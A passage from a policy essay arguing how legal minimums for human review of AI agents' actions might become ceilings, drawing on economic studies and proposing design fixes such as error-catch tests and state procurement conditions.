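A minimum standard can become a ceiling even without preemption, if firms aim only to meet it. The clearest evidence that firms aim at legal thresholds comes from cars. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod studied the American tax on new cars that travel fewer than 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax starts at $1,000 and rises in steps, so a carmaker that improves a model from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves buyers $1,000 each. Window stickers round fuel economy to the nearest whole number, which creates similar thresholds for every car. Sallee and Slemrod found unusually many models just above the thresholds and unusually few just below, a pattern economists call bunching.

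A shortage of car models just below a legal threshold suggests that carmakers improved those cars slightly to reach it. If they had let better cars slip down to the threshold, there would be a shortage further above it. The shortage shows that firms respond precisely to a legal threshold, but not that the threshold made careful firms worse.

Suppose five vendors spend 2, 4, 6, 10 and 14 minutes reviewing each risky action by their agents. Each vendor's number of accidents per year is 60 divided by its review time in minutes. A new law then requires at least 6 minutes per review.

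| | Minutes per action at the five vendors | Average | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2, 4, 6, 10, 14 | 7.2 | 65 |
| Floor, and only the laxest vendors change | 6, 6, 6, 10, 14 | 8.4 | 40 |
| Floor, and careful vendors drift down | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 50 |

In the last row the average review is shorter than before the law, but accidents still fall because the first few minutes of review prevent the most. Drift does more damage when few vendors were lax before the law. If the vendors had started at 5, 6, 10, 14 and 14 minutes, there would have been about 37 accidents without a floor and 50 after everyone settled at 6. A regulator that looked only after the law took effect would see five vendors at 6 minutes in both cases, so it should measure review times before it sets a minimum.

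Careful firms could reduce their oversight toward the legal minimum for several reasons. A company that has met the legal standard can tell customers and courts that it complied with the law, and its managers may find it harder to justify spending more. A legal minimum can also make that level of oversight respectable, which weakens the penalty that customers impose in an assurance game.

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, suggests how a minimum standard might become a ceiling. The researchers studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for collecting children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently began to treat lateness as something they could buy. The result may not carry over to companies or to larger fines.

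There is also evidence that some firms do more than the minimum. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2008) studied American pulp and paper mills, many of which discharged less pollution than the law allowed. When regulators fined a mill, even mills already below their limits cut their discharges further. One reason mills stay below their limits is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that aims exactly at its limit will sometimes exceed it.

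Lawmakers can make a minimum standard less likely to become a ceiling by testing how well reviewers catch errors instead of setting a headcount. A company that has to employ one overseer for every ten agents can hire exactly that many. A company whose reviewers have to catch 16 of 20 planted errors can't safely train them to catch just 80%, because reviewers who catch 80% on average will still fail more than a third of the time. A company that fears failing will train its reviewers to do better than the law requires.

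None of this evidence comes from AI companies, which have had too few binding minimums for researchers to see whether they settle at them. Once a law applies, researchers could check whether the voluntary practices that OpenAI says go beyond its legal duties drift down to the legal minimum.

### Keeping a floor from becoming a ceiling

The simplest way to keep a federal floor from becoming a legal ceiling is to let states set stricter standards, as the Fair Labor Standards Act does for wages. But states can still impose a ceiling on themselves. Some have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which bar their regulators from setting pollution rules stricter than the federal ones, and a state that fears losing AI companies might pass a similar law for oversight.

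Scheduled increases, like those in the first federal minimum wage, work against both versions of the problem, because a firm that does only the minimum still has to keep improving. Such increases are harder to set for oversight, since nobody knows whether one person should watch fewer agents in 2030 or many more. Japan's Top Runner programme avoids such predictions by basing future energy standards on the most efficient products already on sale. A regulator could similarly base its next standard on the review practices of the most careful vendors, but those vendors might then hold back improvements to keep the standard from rising.

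The FRONTIER Act would instead require the Commerce Department to reconsider its minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. This answers the complaint that federal rules don't get updated. But the department could loosen its rules as well as tighten them, and if states can't add their own, a looser federal rule would lower protection everywhere at once.

The race can start again if the floor expires, but if the bar on stricter state laws expires, states get their power back and Congress has to justify taking it away again. Congress doesn't always let such bars lapse. In 1998 it banned states from taxing internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date on a bar against state AI laws is better than none, but companies would have years to build support for renewing the bar.

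Rewards can keep firms above the minimum even where states can't require more. European ports inspect low-risk ships less often, and a state could do the same for vendors whose reviewers catch far more planted errors than the law requires. Section 9(c) of the U.S. House bill also preserves states' power over what AI systems they buy and how they use them, so California could refuse to buy any agent whose developer didn't keep people on call during its tests. Other customers would benefit too if the developer kept a single test procedure. But a reward reaches only firms that want it, and a developer that sells nothing to states could ignore their purchasing conditions.
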